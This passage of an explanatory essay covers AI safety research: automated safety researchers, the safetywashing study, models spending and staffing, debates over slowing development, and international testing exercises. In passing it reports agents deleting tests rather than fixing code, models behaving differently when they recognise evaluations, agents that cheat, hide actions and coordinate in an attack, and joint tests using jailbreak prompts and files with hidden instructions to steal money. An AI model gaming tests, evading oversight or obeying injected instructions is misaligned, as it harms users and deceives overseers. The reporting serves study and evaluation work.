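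In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic published more direct evidence of progress. Automated researchers, AI systems that carry out research tasks themselves, mitigated all ten failures the study targeted. The study also compared them with 28 human researchers, and such comparisons will matter more as agents take on more of the work. If agents can do useful safety research, a company can expand it by buying computing power as well as by hiring. The shortage of experienced researchers would then be less of an obstacle, although people would still have to decide whether to trust the results.

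Mitigating ten out of ten failures is a good result, but mitigation makes a failure rarer or less harmful and may not eliminate it. Known failures are also easier for any researcher, human or automated, because somebody has already noticed and described the problem, and there is some way to tell whether a fix has helped. The agents at OpenAI, by contrast, caused trouble partly because nobody had noticed what they were doing.

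### Why a successful repair may not last

Researchers can count how often the coding agent deletes a program's tests instead of repairing the program, change the training and count again. If deletions fall from 20 in every 100 tasks to zero, they have clearly achieved something. But they still don't know what the agent has learned, because it would get the same perfect score whether it now repairs the program as they intended, leaves the tests alone only when the task looks like an evaluation, or has found a different shortcut that nobody is counting.

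The less welcome explanations become more likely as models improve. Researchers can rule out that a weak model behaves differently in evaluations if it can't recognise them, but they can't rule this out for a model that recognises 85% of its tests. More capable models can also fail in new ways. Researchers could not have studied a joint attack on a company by about 700 agents when models were still unable to plan an attack.

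Many industries became safer by repairing one known failure after another, and AI developers could do the same. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, pointed to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, which learned to manage serious risks through incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. Each repair may prevent a whole class of accidents, and engineers get better at predicting the next one. Repairing known failures is therefore worthwhile even though others might exist.

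Lu also warned that these practices may not be enough for more capable agents. Unlike aircraft parts, AI models can behave differently when they are inspected, and companies replace them with poorly understood new designs every few months, much faster than airlines replace their fleets. Cybersecurity is a closer comparison because attackers adapt to defences, but companies have worked on computer security for decades and attackers still break in regularly.

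Researchers could strengthen their evidence by testing a repair on failures they had hidden from its designers. They could also choose a method in advance, apply it unchanged to the next generation of models, and publish how much of the benefit remained. If a method kept working for several generations, that would not guarantee success on the next, but researchers could use the record to estimate how well it might do. De Zoete and Burnikell complained that reliable evidence of this kind does not exist for substantially more capable systems.

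### Safety scores that track capability

Even a safety score that rises over several generations of models can be misleading. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues studied the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers use to measure AI safety. They suspected that many of these tests mostly measured how capable a model was. If so, a developer could make a more capable model and present its higher safety scores as progress in safety.

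They first collected many models' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and other general abilities. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so the researchers could use a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine the results into a single capability score for each model. They then calculated the correlation between that score and the models' results on each safety test. A correlation near 1 means that the safety test ranks models in almost the same order as the capability score does, while one near 0 means that it measures something else.

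Scores on many of the safety tests correlated strongly with capability. On a truthfulness test that asks about common misconceptions, for example, a model with more knowledge will avoid more of the mistakes, even if its developers have done nothing to make it more honest. Other tests showed little connection with capability, and on some, such as tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous.

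When scores on a safety test correlate highly with general capability, safety research deserves less of the credit for higher scores, though users benefit from fewer mistakes whatever the cause. For example, if models with a given gain in capability usually improve by eight points on the test, and a new model with that gain improves by ten, only the extra two points suggest that the developer's safety work made a difference. Even those might be chance. Comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the safety technique and one without, would show the technique's effect more clearly.

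The models and tests of 2024 are out of date, but the problem has probably become worse in one respect, because models get better at recognising tests as they become more capable. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, its safety scores will rise with that ability, even if its behaviour in real use does not change.

The British institute's result on safeguards is less open to this objection. Its experts measured how much work it took to get past each model's safeguards, and the institute did not attribute the differences between models to general ability. In GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks, the more capable model behaved worse once its filters were off. Developers therefore can't rely on greater capability to make their models safer, even though it improves the scores on many safety tests.

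## How much research would be enough

People can't judge whether the safety effort is adequate from better safeguards and more papers alone. They first have to decide what it should achieve. In 2023 a group of scientists proposed spending a fixed share of AI research budgets on safety. In 2025 an economist proposed a standard based on how much people should pay to avoid a small risk of dying. Meeting either standard would take far more spending than there is today. The money might still not make AI safe in time, and some critics would rather spend it elsewhere or slow AI development down.

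### A third of AI research budgets

On 24 October 2023, a group of scientists that included three Turing Award winners and a Nobel laureate asked companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research funding on safety and ethical use (Carrier Management, 2023). The final version of their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), appeared in *Science* in May 2024. The statement from the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, on 31 October 2023, repeated the demand for a third from developers and called on governments to fund academic and nonprofit work "in at least the same proportion", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Six people signed both documents, including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell, so the two demands are not independent judgements.

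The documents cover different kinds of research. The October statement calls for AI safety research from companies, and for research on safety and governance from governments. The longer list in *Science* includes interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities, but also work on bias, on the values of different populations, and on society's defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. A company could count a lot of work towards this third that most headcounts of safety researchers leave out. The estimate that 3% of staff at four leading companies work on safety is also a share of all employees, not just researchers. The gap between 3% and 33% is therefore only a rough guide to how far the companies fall short.

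Neither document explains the choice of a third. Bengio and colleagues add only that the sum would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". This is loose, because a company that spent the other two-thirds on capabilities would spend twice as much on them as on safety. The scientists' arguments support a large increase but no particular number. They estimated that 1–3% of AI publications were about safety and argued that bigger models were unlikely to solve safety problems automatically. They also admitted they didn't know whether technical work could solve these problems in time.

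Setting safety spending at a fixed third of the AI research budget has some odd effects. A company with a $6 billion budget would have to spend $2 billion on safety. If it doubled the budget, it would have to spend $4 billion, even if the list of unsolved problems had not changed. It could also reach a third without hiring a single safety researcher, by cutting capabilities research or relabelling some of it as safety research. The demand is still somewhat useful as a minimum, because it is easy to remember and a company that accepted it would have to say what it counts as safety research.

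Most AI researchers agree that safety deserves more attention. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors at leading machine-learning venues since 2016. In its 2023 survey, about 70% of respondents said society should give safety research more priority, up from about half in 2016. This is good evidence that the concern goes well beyond the people who signed the two documents. But respondents could have answered "more" whether they wanted safety's share to rise from 3% to 4% or to a third.

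### The price of a 1% risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value that American agencies place on preventing one death, about $10 million, when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This figure reflects what people would pay to reduce a small risk of dying, not the price of any particular person's life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

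If advanced AI carries a 1% risk of killing everyone, and a life is valued at $10 million, each person should be willing to pay up to $100,000 (1% of $10 million) to remove that risk. That is more than annual American GDP per person, which is about $85,000. But the $100,000 protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years, so people could spread the payments over 20 years, at $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP. Jones notes that the United States lost about 4% of GDP when people cut back their activities to avoid Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. He adds that there is little sense this was the right amount.

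The 1% is a guess, though a low one compared with AI researchers' estimates. In the latest AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, the median estimate was 10% and the average 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied. The question also covered any permanent and similarly severe loss of human power, and it was not limited to the next decade or two. It would therefore be a mistake to use 10% instead of 1% in Jones's calculation.

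Jones then built a model to find the best amount to spend. A typical person has income y and divides it between consumption, c, and reducing the risk, x. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The person chooses x to make this total as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption, δ(x) is the risk that remains after spending x, and V is the value of the rest of the person's life. The factor β discounts V a little because those years lie in the future. The person should keep spending on reducing the risk until another dollar would do no more good there than if it were spent on consumption.

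The answer depends heavily on how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones assumed that

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending at all and φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove. The constant α determines how fast the removable part shrinks, and each further dollar achieves less than the one before. To choose α, Jones asked how much of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a whole year's GDP on it.

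| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

With the baseline figures, Jones found it best to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When he changed one assumption at a time, the best amount ranged from 5.9% (if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk) to 29.5% (if people also cared about one future generation). He then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, and the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the simulations it was best to spend at least 1%, and in 33% it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very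 low or spending did little to reduce it.

These percentages look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Jones appears to have weighed the benefit against one year of spending instead of ten. If all ten years count, the first dollar in the baseline case buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero.

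Present spending may still be inadequate, because the baseline also uses a very pessimistic estimate of how much spending reduces risk. It assumes that a year of American GDP, roughly $29 trillion, would remove only a quarter of the total risk. The first few billion dollars might reduce risk by much more than that estimate implies.

Jones also made a quicker estimate that avoids this assumption. He supposed that raising spending by 1% would reduce the risk by at least 0.01% of its size, and calculated that the best amount to spend was about 1.8% of GDP a year. Dividing by ten to correct for the length of the period leaves 0.18%, or about $50 billion a year for the United States. This is still around 90 times what private funders gave to AI safety worldwide in 2025, though the estimate rests on a guess about how effective the spending would be.

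Since nobody knows how effective the spending would be, it may be more useful to turn the question around and ask how far the risk would have to fall to justify a given sum. At $10 million a life and with about 340 million Americans, the figures are:

| Fall in the risk of everyone's death | Worth per person | Worth to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $100,000 | $34 trillion |
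| 0.1 percentage points | $10,000 | $3.4 trillion |
| 0.01 percentage points | $1,000 | $340 billion |
| 0.0001 percentage points | $10 | $3.4 billion |

The $550 million that private funders gave in 2025 would have been worth spending if it lowered the risk by about one part in six million. That threshold is very low, and it would be lower still if the calculation counted people outside the United States. But nobody can measure so small a change, and some safety work may raise the risk by making models more useful, which speeds up their development. The calculation also applies to any way of reducing the risk, so it could justify spending on better cybersecurity or vaccines just as well as research on AI models. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

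### Can more researchers make up for lost time?

Research that arrives too late may not lower the risk at all, however cheap it was. A simple formula helps to compare staff with time. Suppose that N researchers working for t years produce

output = N^λ × t

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well additional researchers add up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers do twice as much work. If λ is 0.5, they do only about 1.4 times as much, because some duplicate each other's experiments and others have to wait for results, supervisors or chips.

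Finishing the same work in half the time requires doubling N^λ, which takes four times as many researchers if λ = 0.5. The next table starts from the roughly 600 technical safety researchers counted in 2025 and shows how many people it would take to do ten years of their work in less time.

| Time available | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 5 years | 1,200 | 2,400 | about 6,000 |
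| 2 years | 3,000 | 15,000 | about 128,000 |

No one has reliably measured λ for safety research, and it must differ between tasks. A hundred people can attack a hundred different safeguards without getting in each other's way, but a problem in which each experiment depends on the result of the last is much harder to divide up. A large budget could make up for a late start if λ is close to 1, but almost no budget could if λ is 0.3.

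Funding also takes time to produce useful research. *Expert Survey* (2025) describes a shortage of researchers with the necessary technical skills and considerable uncertainty about which research would reduce risk most for the effort. It asked people in industry, universities and civil society to rate 105 research areas by importance and likelihood of progress. The concern was that funders would otherwise follow the best-known laboratories and the current fashion. AI systems that do safety research may ease the shortage of researchers, but they need a lot of computing power.

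A company can take that computing power from its customers or from capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a company that uses 50% of its computing for capabilities research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Taking more from customers deprives them of services now. Taking it from capabilities research delays better models, but gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each new level of capability. Taking it from customers is usually the smaller loss if they can use the chips as soon as capabilities research no longer needs them. However, according to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing costs were for uses other than serving paying customers. For a company like that, Gan found that taking the computing from capabilities research was the smaller loss.

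In one of Gan's scenarios, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if nothing changes. Moving computing power from serving customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts it to 51%. In a milder scenario, the chance falls from 25% to 14%. Gan took the starting risks from other people's judgements and assumed how well safety research works, so these figures are not forecasts. The advice to start early is more useful, since early results can protect every later model.

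Researchers outside the companies also need access to the models they want to study. According to LBC, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model even from Britain's AI Security Institute. More government funding for the institute wouldn't necessarily improve its access.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think much of this debate starts from the wrong assumptions. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. After a capable system is invented, businesses have to reorganise around it, workers have to learn to use it, and regulators have to decide where it is safe enough. In their view, these steps slow adoption most where mistakes would be worst, such as in hospitals and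 power stations, and society has time to learn from smaller accidents along the way.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that safety is not mainly a property of the model. The same polite email could be honest marketing or part of a fraud, and a model asked to write it often lacks the information to distinguish the two. Researchers could spend years training models to refuse harmful requests and still not stop the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into defences at the point of attack, such as email filters and patched software, and into ordinary regulation of the industries that use AI. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI, and they don't depend on correct forecasts of superintelligence. They regard loss of control as speculative, and expect familiar engineering methods, such as limited permissions and constant monitoring, to deal with much of it.

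If they are right, the share of an AI company's budget that goes to safety is a poor measure of whether people are safe. The security budgets of hospitals and banks would be a better one. Their view also fits a lower starting risk in Jones's model. If that risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, even his uncorrected calculation puts the best amount at zero.

Some researchers share parts of this view. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Most thought the main dangers were how people might use AI and its effects on society, and 52.4% thought human-level AI would need a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The attack on Hugging Face also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because a standard security measure, better isolation of OpenAI's agents, would have stopped it.

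But the same attack exposes a gap in their argument. Slow adoption gives hospitals and banks time to prepare, but it gives much less protection against an accident inside an AI company, where staff use new models immediately, often to build the next ones. The attack came during training and testing, before slow adoption could have hindered the agents. If dangerous behaviour can appear at that stage, somebody has to understand the models themselves.

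Resilience also needs research. Bengio and colleagues included it in the work that their proposed third would pay for, and argued that defenders who want to rely on powerful AI must first learn how to make it safe. So the practical disagreement is largely over how to divide the money. Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against spending nearly all of it on models, but a weaker one for neglecting loss of control, which so far accounts for very few of the safety papers at major conferences.

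### The case for buying time

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that safety research cannot succeed in time at anything like its present pace. Training rewards a model for its behaviour, but developers cannot choose the goals it ends up with. A superintelligent system would therefore probably have goals its developers never intended, and it would be able to defeat any attempt to stop it. Researchers can test their methods only on systems too weak to do this, so the first real test would be on a system strong enough to defeat them, and they would have no chance to learn from failure. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should halt the development of such systems everywhere.

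Very large budgets would not answer this argument. If a method has to work the first time under conditions nobody can reproduce beforehand, ten times as many researchers may produce ten times as many methods with the same untested weakness. Some people doing the work are not much more optimistic. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who sees no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, wrote that he and his colleagues were "not clearly on track" to solve the problem, as LBC reported. His colleague Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing the companies of "gambling with our lives".

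The argument is weakest where it assumes a sharp break between systems too weak to be dangerous and systems too strong to control. Capabilities have grown in steps, and models now cheat, hide what they have done and coordinate with one another while people can still catch them and study how it happened. Lessons from these models may or may not carry over to stronger ones. Researchers have little evidence either way, which justifies serious doubt but not certainty that everyone would die.

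*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes a milder case for slowing down. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the 2023 calls to pause AI made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. He compared studying the alignment of that period's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them. He believes an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for alignment, interpretability, more thorough testing and better day-to-day operations.

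The formula for staff and time shows why an extra year could matter so much, especially compared with hiring when little time remains. If λ is 0.5 and five years remain, one extra year is worth the same as 44% more researchers. If only two years remain, it is worth more than doubling their number, and if one year remains, it is worth quadrupling it. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one at OpenAI could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

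Delay also has downsides. In slides on the economics of AI risk, Jones (2025) considered a bargain in which AI brings rapid economic growth but also a one-time risk of killing everyone. People who are fairly averse to risk would accept no more than about a 2% chance of extinction, because extra consumption adds little to their wellbeing. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, even they would accept a chance of about 25%.

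A delay only postpones those benefits, so it is easier to justify than giving them up. About 0.9% of Americans die each year. If AI could halve that rate as soon as it arrived, waiting one year would lead to additional deaths equal to about 0.45% of the population. Counting only the lives of that population, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of everyone dying by more than 0.45 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could easily believe that a year of research would achieve this, but someone who puts it at 1% would have to believe that the year would remove nearly half of it.

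In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so to halve its speed, a company would have to cut its computing for capabilities research to a quarter. Slowing down also means spending longer with each risky model, and every extra month brings more opportunities for misuse or accidents.

AI researchers are divided on whether slowing AI development is worth it. Playtech reported that almost 40% of respondents to the Cybernews poll wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. The higher figure includes people who want to stop altogether, and it may come from the same poll. The Cybernews poll had only 103 respondents, so it is weak evidence about the whole field.

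On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would slow down a little on its own. It moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, no incident prompted this. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that it will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop future ones.

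The change in staff probably matters more than the delay. If two years remain, a six-week delay adds about 6% to the research the same people can do. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic, so another 100 people could nearly double that number. With λ = 0.5, that would raise the safety staff's output by about a third, although many of the new people will work on security rather than research. The company can also keep them in these jobs after January.

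Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants laws that limit how far AI can improve itself and how fast the most capable models advance. He also believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it, and that even the best practices Anthropic is trying to spread are "woefully inadequate". Amodei has a commercial interest in a plan that lets Anthropic keep building, though the company's choice to delay its next model suggests that it doesn't care only about sales.

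A delay by one company adds little time for anyone else. The leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones, according to Mathur. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's first essay, but President Trump and China's state-run Global Times rejected it. If a rival trains the first critically dangerous model on its original schedule, Anthropic's six-week delay will have given safety researchers no extra time.

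## How countries research AI safety together today

Unlike a delay by one company, a research finding can help everyone, even if only one country paid for it. Governments and scientists have set up several ways to share the work, but so far they mostly share evidence reviews, lists of priorities and test methods, along with a small amount of money.

### Why separate national budgets fall short

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points out that safety research, as a public good, may attract too little money by default. A simple model shows how large the shortfall could be. Suppose that spending x on safety research worldwide brings benefits worth

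b × ln(x)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and b measures in dollars how valuable the research is. Each doubling of x adds the same benefit, so later dollars add less than earlier ones. When the world already spends x, one more dollar brings b/x dollars of benefit. More spending is worthwhile until b/x falls to 1, so the best total is x = b.

Countries that decide separately stop spending much earlier. Suppose the country that gains most receives a quarter of the benefit. One more dollar then brings it only b/(4x), so it stops at x = b/4. The other countries each receive a smaller share and would stop even sooner, so they pay nothing and use what the leading country funds. Total spending is therefore a quarter of the best amount.

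If b were $40 billion, for example, the world would spend $10 billion instead of $40 billion. The missing $30 billion would have brought benefits worth about $55 billion. The leading country would not pay the $30 billion alone, because its quarter of those benefits is worth only about $14 billion. But if all countries divided the $30 billion in proportion to their benefits, the leading country would pay $7.5 billion for that $14 billion, and every other country would also gain more than it paid.

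The model also shows how a joint fund can fail to increase research. If a second country puts in $3 billion, the leading country can cut its own budget from $10 billion to $7 billion, and the total doesn't change. The fund adds research only if its members agree not to make such cuts. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), agreements on AI safety may not outlast an election, because new leaders often put competitiveness ahead of cooperation.

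Nobody has measured b, and the model leaves out several things, most importantly that companies profit from making their products safe. A bank won't buy an AI agent that leaks its customers' data, so developers have reason to pay for research on leaks whatever governments do. If a company could capture half the benefit of some research through higher sales, it would spend up to b/2 on it, twice as much as the leading country. The shortfall in research on ordinary reliability is therefore probably small.

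The model also assumes that every finding reaches everyone, which isn't true if an institute or company keeps its research secret. It counts only money as a contribution, although some countries can offer things that others can't easily buy, such as access to unreleased models or native speakers of Kiswahili.

### Shared reviews of the evidence

The governments that met at Bletchley Park commissioned the International AI Safety Report to give them a common account of what advanced AI can do and what might go wrong. More than 90 experts worked on the first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A team of more than 30 wrote the second, and outside specialists, companies and civil society groups commented on drafts. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

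A government takes part in the report by nominating one adviser. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the advisers gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. Governments therefore could not remove findings they disliked, but they are not required to accept the findings, and the report makes no policy recommendations.

Both the United States and China backed the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues list 29 countries as backers of the 2026 edition, including China, Britain, France, India, Japan, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, along with the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. The United States commented on earlier versions but declined to back the final one, and it is unclear whether it objected to the contents or was withdrawing from international commitments more generally. Its decision probably made little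 difference to the text, since many American researchers helped to write and review it. But the government with the most power over frontier developers no longer endorses the report.

The United Nations has since started a second review through the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established on 26 August 2025. Its 40 members come from five world regions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, co-chair the panel. The founding resolution allows at most two members of any nationality, including Chinese and American.

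The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all 193 UN member states can meet. Its members first met in person in April 2026 and published their *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, five days before the first dialogue opened in Geneva. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, culture and human rights, so only part of it is about safety. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel also writes short briefs on urgent matters, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and its next annual report should appear in time for the second dialogue in May 2027.

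Because Bengio leads both reviews, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate assessments would be. The UN panel's advantage is that every government had a say in appointing it, including the many that sent no adviser to the other report. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends giving the panel a "guiding and coordinating role" within the UN and making it responsible for guiding international efforts to explain AI science to the public. The panel would still be explaining research that others had paid for and carried out.

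### Agreeing on what to study

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring leading Chinese and Western scientists together without their governments. Chinese scientists have been equal partners from the beginning. Participants contribute their time and reputations and produce short joint statements. In Beijing in March 2024, the group proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. In Venice that September, it asked governments to set up funds for research on safety and verification.

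No government has to act on these statements. Their main effect may have been on the scientists, who got used to drafting texts together. Three signers of the 2023 statement, Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell, now sit on the steering committee of a larger project in Singapore.

Singapore invited scientists, companies and officials to agree on research priorities in April 2025 and again in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) reports more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and from the British, Japanese and Korean institutes. The organisers drafted the document from the International AI Safety Report and similar documents, then revised it over several rounds of comments.

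China is well represented. Five of the 14 members of the steering committee work at Chinese organisations, including two at Tsinghua University. Employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei contributed, as did researchers from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. Nobody is listed with an American government affiliation.

The 2026 text divides research into assessing risks, developing safer systems, controlling systems in use, and making society more resilient when prevention fails. Resilience has its own heading for the first time, a step towards Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defences outside the model matter. On loss of control, the group wants tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. Scientists from rival countries and companies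 had agreed on these problems months before the directors of the British institute raised them with the prime minister.

Agreement was easier because the text leaves out AI policy and the organisers were looking for broad consensus. The priorities span seven policy areas, from biological weapons to child safety, but the areas aren't ranked for funders and the priorities come with no funding. Bengio and colleagues also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so better research won't help much unless companies have stronger reasons to use it.

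### The network of AI safety institutes

Government institutes do more practical work together. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

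The network's new name no longer contains the word "safety", but it describes the work well. Members contribute staff, software for testing models, and knowledge of languages, and try to make their results comparable. China is not a member, although the network has tested models in Mandarin and Cantonese with help from speakers from other countries.

The network finished its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, when it met in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance advises outside evaluators on choosing suitable tests, getting a model's best performance and keeping proper records. In a separate article, the Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold sensitive details, such as test questions on hacking or on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Publishing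 those questions could help attackers, and developers could end up training new models on them. Some important safety research therefore can't be freely available to everyone, contrary to what the public-good model assumes.

### Three joint tests

The network has published results from three joint testing exercises. The exercises were mainly meant to improve the tests, so the problems that came up during testing matter more than the scores.

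| | Late 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compare methods on one model | Test safeguards in ten languages | Test the safety of AI agents in nine languages, and how to measure hacking skills |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed agents, and two open models for hacking |
| Members taking part | Britain, Singapore, United States | All except the United States | All except the United States |

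In the first exercise, staff from three institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 standard questions in mathematics, reading and general knowledge, and met every week to compare their methods, according to Singapore AISI. Even with standard questions, they had to decide how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long an answer could be. These choices can change a score, so two institutes could test the same model and get different results without either making a mistake.

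Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts covering violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Human reviewers and an AI judge then decided whether each answer was acceptable.

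The human reviewers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Answers in other languages were usually a little worse than those in English. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaking, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts.

The AI judge's verdicts differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The judge often approved answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful advice. In one prompt, a user with a lock of a named man's hair asked about running a DNA test on it. The model's answer mentioned legal and ethical issues but also explained what kind of sample the test would need. The judge accepted this answer, which the human reviewer had rejected.

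Differences in national law also meant that the same answer could be acceptable in one country and unacceptable in another, even if the translation was perfect. The Canadian institute, for example, pointed out that T. S. Eliot's copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so a prompt about misusing *The Waste Land* no longer described an offence there.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third exercise. The institutes gave two AI agents simulated tools and 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport, and an agent passed by refusing. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger, and an agent passed if it didn't obey. The remaining tasks were vague or carried a hidden risk. For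 example, if the user wanted to email someone and two contacts had the same name, a safe agent would ask which one.

The better agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other passed 23%. An agent could fail by doing something dangerous, but also by refusing a harmless request or using a tool incorrectly. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. A single pass rate therefore mixes unsafe behaviour with incompetence, and Seah and colleagues suggest reporting each type of task separately.

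The human reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether an agent's actions were harmful. They found it hard to judge, for instance, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. In doubtful cases, some reviewers still chose a pass or a fail, while others were quicker to mark the task as impossible to assess.

The AI judges disagreed with people much more often than in the second exercise. Depending on the language, one judge differed from the human reviewers in 15–36% of tasks and the other in 23–41%. If an agent began a criminal task and then stopped to ask a question, people counted it as a failure, but some judges counted it as a pass. The judges were generally more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin. An institute that relied on one of them could easily misjudge an agent. Newer models may make better judges, but they can't settle a question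 when the institutes haven't agreed on the answer.

In the hacking part, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two models on 119 security puzzles, using software from the American centre for one set. They changed one setting at a time to see what affected the results. The choice of puzzles mattered most, while changing the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect. One model used up its text allowance on about 81% of the harder puzzles it failed, but doubling the allowance hardly helped. The testers learned little more from ten attempts at each puzzle than from five. Even modest technical results like these can be worth sharing, because other institutes can use them to run cheaper tests.

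The institutes also learned from one exercise to the next. In the third, they used two AI judges instead of one and kept the judges' verdicts off the human reviewers' main worksheet to make copying less likely. There is much less evidence that the exercises affected AI companies. The second and third reports don't show which model got which score, so no developer came under public pressure to fix a poor result.

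### The Alignment Project

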